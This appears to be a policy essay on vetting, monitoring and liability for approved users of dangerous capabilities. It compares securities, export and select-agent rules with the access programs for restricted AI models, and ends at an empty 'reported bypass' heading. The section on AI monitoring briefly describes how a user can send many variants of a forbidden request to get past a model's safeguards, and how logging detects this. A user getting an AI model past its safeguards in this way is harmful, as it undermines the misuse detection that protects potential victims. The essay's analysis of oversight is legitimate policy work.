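An applicant who deserves access today may not deserve it in two years. People fall out with their employers, get into debt or become ill, and some who meant harm from the start show it only after they have access. Investor rules require almost no monitoring for these problems, while laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens face unannounced inspections and must require staff to report concerns about one another.

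### Investors and exporters

Investor rules mostly require eligibility checks only at the time of purchase. An accredited investor who goes bankrupt a month later can keep the shares, and the company has no duty to find out. Under Rule 506(c), a company that has verified an investor once can rely for five years on the investor's written statement that they still qualify, unless it knows otherwise. UK and EU rules require slightly more. A professional client must tell the firm about changes that could affect their status, and a firm that learns a client no longer qualifies must act. Light supervision makes sense when the main danger is a bad purchase, because a later check would not get the money back.

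Exporters must generally keep records of controlled transfers for five years, and the government can demand to see them. US officials also visit recipients abroad. The Commerce Department makes more than a thousand of these end-use checks in a typical recent year, some before it grants a license and some after delivery. Officials try to confirm that the recipient is a real business and that the goods are where they should be. If the department can't verify a recipient, it may put the company on its Unverified List, and exporters can then no longer use license exceptions to ship to it. Checks need the host government's cooperation, and China has often delayed them. In October 2022 Commerce announced that it would move companies toward its much stricter Entity List if their government kept preventing checks.

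End-use checks work better for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor than for drawings, which anyone with access can copy.

### Inspections of select-agent laboratories

A laboratory's registration and each person's approval last up to three years. Inspectors visit before they grant or renew a registration and at least once in between, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). They aim to visit laboratories at the highest containment level every year. They examine security plans, training records, inventories and workspaces, and interview staff. An inspection may take one inspector a day at a simple laboratory, or a team of ten a couple of weeks at a complex one.

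The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 counts 230 registered institutions and 196 inspections, which averages out at about one inspection per institution every 14 months. Most were verification inspections, which cover the parts of a registration with the highest risk of violations:

| Main purpose | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Verification | 141 |
| Renewal of a registration | 24 |
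| Change to a registration | 15 |
| Maximum-containment laboratory | 9 |
| New institution | 5 |
| Compliance problem | 2 |

In 2025 inspectors made two findings serious enough to require urgent action, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of the 164 inspection reports it issued that year. The program suspended or revoked no registrations. One institution began a corrective action plan, a voluntary schedule for fixing serious or recurrent problems under close monitoring. The program referred another institution for investigation over its inventory and records. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters, most of them minor. Nine were losses, and eight of those were record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Another of the 14 matters was a suspected phishing email.

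The program takes the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply. That is plausible, but the number also depends on what inspectors look for. Suspensions have occurred in other years. In 2019 the CDC halted work at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, after finding safety lapses, as The Scientist's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* reports. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspended laboratory must stop all work with select agents but may keep them in secure storage.

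### The GAO's criticism

The GAO concluded in 2017 that the program fell short on all five elements it looks for in effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement. The lack of independence was the most basic problem, because the CDC and the USDA both own laboratories that the program regulates. The two agencies had agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, but in 2015 USDA inspectors led at least three inspections of laboratories the department owned or ran. Officials told the GAO they had overlooked the change in the agreement.

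The GAO also doubted that inspectors spent their time on the greatest risks. Laboratory staff described inspectors checking that a nickname such as "Rob" in one record matched "Robert" in another. Experts objected that inspectors spent hours counting vials, which does little to prevent theft. Many wanted more attention to accidents, which had caused the recent high-profile failures. USDA officials replied that Congress had created the program for security, and that it is far easier for an inspector to check a lock than to check whether staff follow safe procedures every day.

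Both agencies accepted the criticism, and the GAO lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The program wrote a procedure to keep each agency from leading inspections of its own laboratories and commissioned an outside review, which it received in 2019. By 2020 it was scheduling inspections partly by a risk score based on an institution's size, agents and past violations. It also issued inspection reports faster. The CDC missed its 30-day target for about 27% of reports in 2016, while the program met the target every time from 2022 to 2024. These changes improved procedure, but they don't show how much safer the laboratories became. The program is also still run by two agencies that own laboratories, whereas Great Britain gives the job to an independent health and safety regulator.

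### The Bruce Ivins case

Ivins worked at the Army institute at Fort Detrick for almost three decades, mostly on anthrax vaccines. The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins was one of the experts who helped the FBI examine the spores. Investigators concentrated for years on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The government later cleared him and in 2008 agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

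The scientific case against Ivins began with a few odd-looking colonies that grew from the letter spores. Researchers traced their appearance to genetic mutations and developed tests for four of these mutations. The FBI then tested more than a thousand samples of the same anthrax strain, Ames, collected from laboratories. Eight samples contained all four mutations, and investigators traced each one to a flask called RMR-1029 that Ivins kept. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) quotes the Justice Department's summary, which stated that investigators had "conclusively determined" this link by 2007.

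Many other people had access to spores from the flask, so the FBI needed further evidence to single out Ivins. It pointed to the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory on nights shortly before the mailings, and to a sample he submitted in 2002 that lacked the mutations. The envelopes also had printing defects that investigators linked to a post office in Frederick, near the institute. Government Technology described the case as strong but mostly circumstantial. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2010 the government closed the investigation and concluded that he had acted alone (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*), which some of his colleagues have never accepted.

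The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its laboratory methods. Their 2011 report found that the letters contained the Ames strain, that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask, and that there was no sign anyone had added silicon to help the spores spread. But it concluded that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. If the flask was the source, someone must also have grown new spores from it, and the reviewers could not determine how much time or skill this took. They found that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from, and they did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not just the laboratory work.

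Doubts about Ivins's guilt only partly weaken the anthrax case as evidence of insider risk. Investigators found the Ames strain in fewer than twenty laboratories, so the attacker probably had access to one of them or help from someone who did.

The Army also had warnings about Ivins that did not depend on his guilt. In December 2001 he tested and bleached an office area that he suspected was contaminated with anthrax, without telling his superiors. The Army learned of this in 2002 and let him keep working. A federal court later allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to see his medical records, and in 2011 the panel concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him. He had given the Army permission to look at such records, but it had not followed up properly. If the FBI is right that Ivins sent the letters, its own select-agent screening approved him after he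 had sent them.

### Continuing assessment for Tier 1 agents

The government tightened its rules after naming Ivins. President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009. A month later the Army institute halted its select-agent research because of problems with its inventory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. A search then found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in the institute's database. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the CDC and the USDA to identify the agents with the highest risk of misuse and set stricter security standards for them.

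The resulting rules (Federal Register, 2012) created a Tier 1 category for the agents most easily used to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. The rules' timing and content suggest that the Ivins case influenced them, although their stated purpose is to prevent deliberate misuse in general. About half of registered institutions are approved for at least one Tier 1 agent.

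These institutions must assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterward. eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security* sets out the main duties:

- Staff must report incidents or conditions, in themselves or their colleagues, that could affect safe work or the security of the agents.
- The institution must train staff to recognize and report such problems.
- Only people whom the Responsible Official or a deputy has specifically approved may enter outside normal hours.

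The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests annual performance and health evaluations, along with periodic reviews of criminal records and visa status, but leaves the details to each institution. If an assessment shows that someone has become a restricted person, for example because of a criminal indictment, the Responsible Official must end their access immediately.

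Rules like these might have caught Ivins's unreported cleanup, his psychiatric history or his nights alone in the laboratory. But they depend on colleagues willing to report a friend and on managers who act on the report. They can also discourage scientists who fear losing their jobs from seeking psychiatric help.

A more recent incident at Fort Detrick shows how hard insider risk is to remove. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped work at a maximum-containment laboratory it runs there. An unnamed health official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. Maryland lawmakers were still asking in 2026 what an FBI investigation had found, according to *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks, McClain Delaney Press Trump Administration*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen. If the official's account is right, the danger came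 from a personal dispute that no check at entry could have predicted.

### What an AI company can observe

An AI company that hosts its own model can record every request and answer, while a pathogen laboratory may go more than a year between inspections. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days. Most users saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. The rule mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention," under which Anthropic discards each request after automated systems check it.

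Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a system with no record of earlier requests would treat each one as an isolated attempt. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread across sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore stores conversations and deletes them after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can look at anything an automated system flags, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

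The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention and human review of flags by default. But Anthropic lets organizations exempt from retention use the program for internal work without storing any data. Some users with access to restricted capabilities may therefore leave less evidence of misuse than ordinary subscribers do.

Monitoring vetted users is also harder than monitoring the public. An authorized tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit against the same bank, and the AI company hasn't seen the contract that authorizes the tester. A classifier can't tell the two apart from the request alone, but a human reviewer can ask the customer for proof of authorization.

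Keeping requests for thirty days is enough to detect many campaigns but short for an investigation. The FBI used laboratory entry records from 2001 to build its case against Ivins years later. If a victim discovers an attack after two months, Anthropic may have already deleted the relevant requests, unless it flagged them at the time.

### Privacy, trade secrets and customer-held data

Many businesses objected to data retention. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A security team's requests may contain source code and details of unfixed flaws, so stored requests would be valuable to a thief. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that some regulated firms could not adopt the models because storage would breach privacy rules, including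 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation covers personal data and does not ban all storage for security purposes, but a firm may still have to change contracts and notify its customers.

Anthropic replied that it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse or stolen credentials, but send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

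| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Who reviews flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customers must trust outsiders with confidential data |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options | The customer | The customer's staff | The customer may ignore a flag or be involved in the misuse |
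| Zero data retention | Nobody | Nobody, since there is no stored record | Automated checks can't connect requests over time |

Customer-held data works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to know and can quickly find out whose account was used. If the customer is a front company, though, the flag warns the people Anthropic is trying to catch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that even an honest customer has to find staff for the job. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for reviewing a flag and doesn't require customers to report the result. Select-agent laboratories also do much of their own supervision, but government inspectors check that they do it.

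OpenAI has a comparable system called Private Safety Processing, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

### Reporting incidents and losing access

OpenAI's biology program also relies on customers to watch their own staff. The terms require a customer to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. These resemble the Tier 1 duties and the role of the Responsible Official. But the customer confirms them by ticking a box on the application form, and the terms do not provide for inspection visits. OpenAI also monitors use itself, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* states that this monitoring continues after an institution gains access.

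A customer that reports an incident may lose its access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and Anthropic has a similar right if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets the companies stop a suspected attack before proving it. But a hospital could also lose a tool during a security emergency because of a false alarm, and customers have a reason not to report small problems.

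The select-agent program has more steps between a warning and a ban. A laboratory can work through a corrective action plan or lose permission for only part of its work. People whom the FBI identifies as restricted can appeal, although none of the four who did so in 2024 succeeded. Anthropic can also narrow access instead of withdrawing it, but its program page describes no way to appeal a withdrawal.

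The published terms of Anthropic's cyber program and OpenAI's biology program do not provide for outside inspections. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest cyber tier, but this review takes place before access is granted. By the GAO's standards, the companies have the technical expertise and the power to enforce their rules, but they lack independence because they supervise customers who pay them. They also disclose less than the select-agent program, which reports its inspections, suspensions and referrals every year. Anthropic publishes accounts of misuse, but its program page does not include the number of vetted users it has flagged, reviewed or removed.

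## Who is liable when access is misused

Withdrawing a user's access does not compensate the people the user has already harmed. Rules about who pays for that harm also affect how carefully a company checks applicants. If the company never had to pay, it would have little reason to check closely, but making it pay for every mistake would lead it to admit very few people.

Of the three regimes, only investor law has its own compensation system, and it compensates the buyer. Export and select-agent penalties go to the government. If an approved user injures an outsider, the outsider has to rely mostly on ordinary negligence law.

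### Refunds for investors

A company that sells unregistered securities without meeting the conditions of an exemption is liable to its buyers for a refund. Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act, in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*, lets a buyer return the security and recover the price with interest, minus any income the security paid. Buyers must sue for this remedy, called rescission, within a year of the violation, and the seller can't avoid liability by having them sign a waiver.

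Under Section 12(a)(1), the buyer does not have to prove that the seller lied or was careless. The seller also cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, as sellers accused of making misleading statements can. Careful checking protects a seller under Rule 506(c) only because verification is one of the conditions of that exemption.

Under SEC staff guidance, a company keeps the exemption if it took reasonable steps to verify a buyer and reasonably believed the buyer was accredited, even if the buyer was not. A company that took no such steps loses the exemption even if every buyer qualified. If it advertised the offering, it can't use the general exemption for private sales either.

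Suppose a start-up advertises an offering under Rule 506(c) and raises $5 million from 50 people, who each invest $100,000. One of them is not accredited. Ten months later the business is failing, each investor's shares are worth $20,000, and the company has paid no dividends. A refund with 6% simple interest would be $105,000 per investor.

| | Reasonable steps to verify all 50 buyers | No steps to verify anyone |
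|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Survives, even for the sale to the unqualified buyer | Fails for the whole offering |
| Buyers who can claim a refund under Section 12(a)(1) | None | All 50 |
| Most the company could owe | $0 | $5.25 million |
| Unqualified buyer's loss on the shares | $80,000 | None, if the company can pay |

The company's liability depends much more on its checks than on the unqualified buyer. If it checked properly, that buyer bears the loss. Otherwise, the 49 eligible buyers can get their money back too. They would do so only if the shares had fallen, so skipping verification in effect gives every buyer a free option to cancel. That option may be worth little if the company has already spent the money.

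If the start-up checked 49 buyers properly and overlooked one, Rule 508 of Regulation D might preserve the exemption against claims from the other 49. The start-up would have to show that the lapse was insignificant to the offering as a whole and that it had made a good-faith, reasonable attempt to comply.

A buyer's own misconduct rarely defeats a claim. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the Supreme Court limited that defense to narrow circumstances, such as when the buyer acted more as a promoter than as an investor. The Court also held that people, including many brokers, can be liable if they solicit a sale for their own or the seller's financial benefit.

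The SEC can also impose penalties, but these can be small compared with the refunds. Allen Matkins' *SEC Labels Accountant's Letter "Irrelevant" To Rule 506(c)* describes a real estate fund that raised $54 million from about 140 investors without meeting the rule's requirements. The fund's general partner agreed to pay $400,000, less than 1% of the money raised.

UK law gives courts more discretion. Someone who invested because of an unlawful promotion can usually recover the money under section 30 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. But a court can let the firm keep it if that would be fair, and must consider whether the firm reasonably believed the promotion was lawful.

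### Export penalties without proof of intent

An exporter can face a civil penalty for releasing technical data without authorization, even by honest mistake. The maximum per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is about $1.27 million under ITAR and about $375,000 under the EAR. The government can also bar a company from exporting. Careful compliance can reduce the penalty but is not a complete defense.

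In the largest recent ITAR settlement over technical data, the defense company RTX (formerly Raytheon Technologies) agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million for 750 violations between 2017 and 2023. Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* describes the violations as largely inadvertent. Some occurred because the company had misclassified its exports, and others because employees took data on trips abroad. The penalty averaged about $267,000 per violation, far below the maximum.

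The State Department suspended $100 million of RTX's $200 million penalty on the condition that RTX spend it on compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations*. The company also had to hire an outside compliance officer for at least two years and undergo at least one external audit.

Boeing agreed to a $51 million penalty in 2024, mainly over technical data that reached foreign employees and contractors. Nicodemus (2024) reports that most of the violations dated from before 2020. Boeing had made 24 voluntary disclosures over nearly five years, and the State Department suspended $24 million of the penalty, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$51 million fine, compliance measures imposed for export violations*.

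These settlements have not ended the problem. In August 2026 the US subsidiary of BAE Systems agreed to pay $36 million over 104 alleged violations. Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports that the violations included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China and continued until March 2025. The company had disclosed all but one itself, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations*.

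The Commerce Department also penalizes mistakes. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) notes that the department's cases this year have involved flawed legal interpretations and weak compliance processes as well as deliberate evasion. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

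A company can be liable when its own staff undermine its customer checks. In 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling its products to a Chinese military university through a front customer. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, and got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported the conduct itself.

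Voluntary disclosure can also protect a company from criminal prosecution. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014) describes a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting companies that made complete disclosures on their own initiative. The policy did not cover individuals, so an employee who reports a violation to the company's lawyers may protect the company more than themselves. Disclosure is also good evidence that a violation was not willful.

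### Willfulness and the Roth case

Criminal liability under both sets of export rules requires a willful violation, and each violation carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Courts have had to decide how much a defendant must know about the law. The leading example is the case of J. Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor who took data from a military drone project to China.

A jury convicted Roth of one count of conspiracy, 15 counts of illegal exports and one count of wire fraud. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the US Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not convict Roth if he had acted negligently, by accident or in the good-faith belief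 that his conduct was legal.

There was strong evidence that Roth knew about the restrictions. He had signed a subcontract acknowledging the export controls. The university's export-control officer told him that the data was controlled and that he could not take data from the project's second phase abroad. His business partner also got him to agree not to take project data to China. He then traveled there with a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop that contained controlled files. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but the law did not require prosecutors to show that China had gained anything from them. Roth also had a Chinese student email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

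Roth also argued that the data was not yet military because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The judges replied that the controls covered every stage of a project whose final goal was a military drone.

Roth received 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Prosecutors did not charge the university. Its warnings did not stop him, but they helped distinguish its legal position from his. When a gatekeeper gives clear warnings and keeps records of them, a user will find it much harder to claim that they misunderstood the rules.

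### Institutions and scientists under the select-agent rules

A laboratory that breaks the select-agent rules can face civil fines, and so can the people involved. In 2002, Congress set the maximums at $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Inflation adjustments have since raised them to more than $400,000 and $800,000. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the rules.

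The Responsible Official must have the authority to make the institution comply, and must inspect its select-agent laboratories every year and report incidents. An official who neglects these duties risks a personal fine. But the official is not automatically liable under the rules for a scientist's crime, and the institution usually pays when its procedures fail. In 2008, for example, Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million over violations that included failing to report promptly that a worker had caught brucellosis in the laboratory.

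Criminal law focuses on possession, transfer and use. Under 18 U.S.C. 175b, a restricted person who possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum is five years for someone who knowingly possesses an agent without the required registration, or who transfers one to a recipient they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is not registered. Developing or holding a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence.

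Most of the convictions of Thomas Butler, the Texas Tech plague researcher who reported 30 vials missing, were for financial crimes. Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts, and in December 2003 a jury convicted him of 47. Three concerned the plague samples he had sent to Tanzania, and the other 44 involved fraud and theft over research payments that prosecutors said he had kept from the university. The jury cleared him of smuggling plague into the United States and of lying to the FBI about the missing vials. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

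Many scientists considered Butler's prosecution excessive. Some may have learned from it that reporting a problem is dangerous, because his report started the investigation. Companies that disclose export violations can usually expect a lighter penalty, which gives them a better reason to come forward.

None of these fines compensates people who become ill. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die in the 2001 anthrax attacks, had to sue the federal government for negligence, arguing that it had failed to secure the anthrax at Fort Detrick. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling extremely hazardous material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep it from unauthorized people. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting liability.

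### Contracts for restricted AI models

Liability between an AI company and its vetted customers depends mainly on their contract. The published terms of OpenAI's biology program place most of the risk on the customer.

A customer guarantees that its application is "true and correct in all respects," but the employee who submits the form declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable diligence. The customer could therefore breach its guarantee through a mistake that a careful employee could not have noticed.

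OpenAI may approve uses ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but each customer is limited to the uses in its own application. A laboratory approved for diagnostic work may breach the contract if it starts designing therapies, even when the new work is harmless.

The most expensive term is the indemnity. The customer must cover OpenAI's legal costs and anything OpenAI has to pay a third party because someone used the customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms. OpenAI does not have to show that the customer was careless. Since the clause covers "any use" of the credentials, OpenAI could argue that the customer must pay even when a thief used a stolen login. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from agreeing to the indemnity.

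The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same exception.

Suppose a university pays $50,000 a year, a researcher misuses the model, and a victim wins $3 million from OpenAI. The university would owe OpenAI the full $3 million plus legal fees. If OpenAI instead breached the contract and ruined a $200,000 experiment, the university could normally recover no more than $50,000, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted willfully. OpenAI promises to cover some claims against customers, but its *Service Terms* and standard agreement limit that promise to intellectual property claims.

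The indemnity gives an institution a strong reason to supervise its researchers, which it can do better than OpenAI can. But the indemnity only works if the customer can pay. A front company set up to obtain the model would have disappeared before OpenAI could collect. The indemnity may also discourage small laboratories that could not survive one large claim.

If a customer breaks the rules, OpenAI can demand more documents, attach new conditions to access or take the customer to court. A firm that wants to serve clients with Anthropic's restricted cyber models must accept a separate partner agreement and name a company officer who signs off on the service. This makes it harder for the firm's leadership to claim ignorance, although the officer does not answer to a government agency as a Responsible Official in select-agent research does.

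### What an outside victim could recover

A victim outside the contract can't enforce its terms, and OpenAI's agreement explicitly gives third parties no rights. But the contract can't take away the victim's right to sue under general law. Suppose a vetted security tester uses a restricted model to break into a hospital's computers for ransom, and the hospital has to cancel surgery for a week. The hospital has three possible defendants.

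The hospital's clearest claim is against the tester. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, lets victims sue an attacker for some losses. But the tester may have little money or live in a country that won't enforce a US judgment.

The tester's employer has more money, but employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, and a private extortion scheme usually falls outside that. The hospital would have a better case against the employer if it had ignored warnings about the tester or left its account open to the tester after firing them.

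A claim against the AI company would be the hardest to win. The hospital would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, acted unreasonably and thereby caused the harm. Courts are often reluctant to blame a supplier for someone else's deliberate crime, especially if the supplier had no particular reason to suspect that person. In many states, the hospital also could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. It could not sue for negligent software design under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which excludes such claims.

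The hospital could argue by analogy to the Stevens case, since the holder of a restricted AI model also keeps it from the public because it is dangerous. A court might reject the comparison because anthrax escapes only if security fails, whereas the AI company gave the tester access on purpose. A closer comparison may be negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for handing a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person they should know is unfit to use it. Under that rule, liability would depend largely on the quality of the company's checks.

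An access program could both help and hurt an AI company in court. Proper vetting is evidence of reasonable care. But the program also shows that the company foresaw this kind of misuse, and its records may contain a warning that nobody followed up on.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws, but most of them create duties to regulators, not compensation for victims:

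| Law or bill | Position in early December 2026 | Effect for a victim of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents; the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but victims gain no right to compensation |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | A defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously; other defenses remain |
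| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with no new right for victims to sue |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines for breaching them since August 2026 | Regulators can fine developers, but the act does not provide compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Individuals can claim for some harm from defective software without proving negligence |
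| AI LEAD Act (US Senate bill) | Proposed | Would let victims sue developers over defective AI systems, and in some cases organizations that deliberately misuse them |
| RISE Act (US Senate bill) | Proposed | Would protect developers from some claims when professionals use AI to serve clients, if the developers publish certain technical information |

None of these specifically decides who pays when a vetted user misuses a model. The EU directive may matter most, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective, and a model that wrote an exploit for an approved tester may have worked as intended. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a patient injured in an attack on a hospital might have a claim, but the hospital would not.

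### Whether good verification should protect the provider

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A safe harbor for AI access could protect a provider from negligence claims if the provider had verified the user to an agreed standard and had no reason to suspect them. The provider would remain liable if it skipped the checks or ignored warnings.

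Supporters of a clear liability standard can argue that uncertainty makes providers cautious in the wrong ways. A provider that fears a huge claim may admit only large companies that could pay an indemnity, and turn away independent researchers and small hospitals that also need access. It might even avoid learning much about its users, in case a court later treated that knowledge as a warning. A clear standard would reward providers for spending money on better checks and give insurers and courts something to measure those checks against.

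The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that once a company has collected the required passport and certificate, it has little legal reason to ask whether the customer's story makes sense. Attackers can also study a published standard and prepare the right documents. A fixed list of requirements soon becomes outdated, and the companies it protects have an incentive to oppose a stricter one. If the protected provider pays nothing, the hospital may bear the whole loss.

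Rule 506(c) is the closest of the older rules to a safe harbor, and it partly answers the paperwork objection. Its listed verification methods are optional, and a company can instead decide what is reasonable from what it knows about the buyer, how it found the buyer and the terms of the offering. An official-looking document doesn't necessarily meet the rule, and the SEC called the accountant's letter in the real estate fund's case irrelevant. Because the rule is flexible, a company can't be sure in advance that its checks are good enough.

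It is harder to copy the investor rule when deciding who bears the remaining loss. An unqualified investor who gets through a reasonable check at least chose to buy the shares, and may have lied to do so, while the hospital did neither. A safe harbor that is fair between a company and its buyer could therefore be unfair to an outsider like the hospital.

Export law offers a middle ground between full liability and none. Careful companies still pay civil penalties, but they pay less if they report violations and fix their procedures. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for providers that promptly report misuse and warn the victims. This would give providers a reason to reveal failures they might otherwise hide, though it would not settle who compensates the hospital.

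Under the select-agent rules, the government checks that a recipient is registered, so a laboratory that ships plague bacteria with approval runs little risk of liability for sending them to an unregistered recipient. An AI provider could reasonably get similar protection for users the government helped to vet, but at Anthropic the government helps vet users only for the highest cyber tier. Approval does not excuse a laboratory from supervising its staff. An AI safe harbor should likewise cover the decision to admit a user, but not a failure to act when that user later behaves suspiciously.

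Compulsory insurance could reduce the unfairness to victims. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability that sellers of approved anti-terrorism products face after a terrorist attack. In return, sellers must carry as much insurance as the Department of Homeland Security requires, so victims have a source of compensation. An AI version would need insurers willing to cover misuse by vetted users, but insurers have very few known cases on which to base a price.

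## The 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to control who could use an AI model hosted on its developer's servers. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

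### From the release to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small number of Project Glasswing partners had Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not permanent residents.

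Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners." Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes its terms, which also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. For a few days, some organizations could therefore use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense only if the government trusted users it could name more than it trusted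 Anthropic's classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research.

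Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The reported bypass

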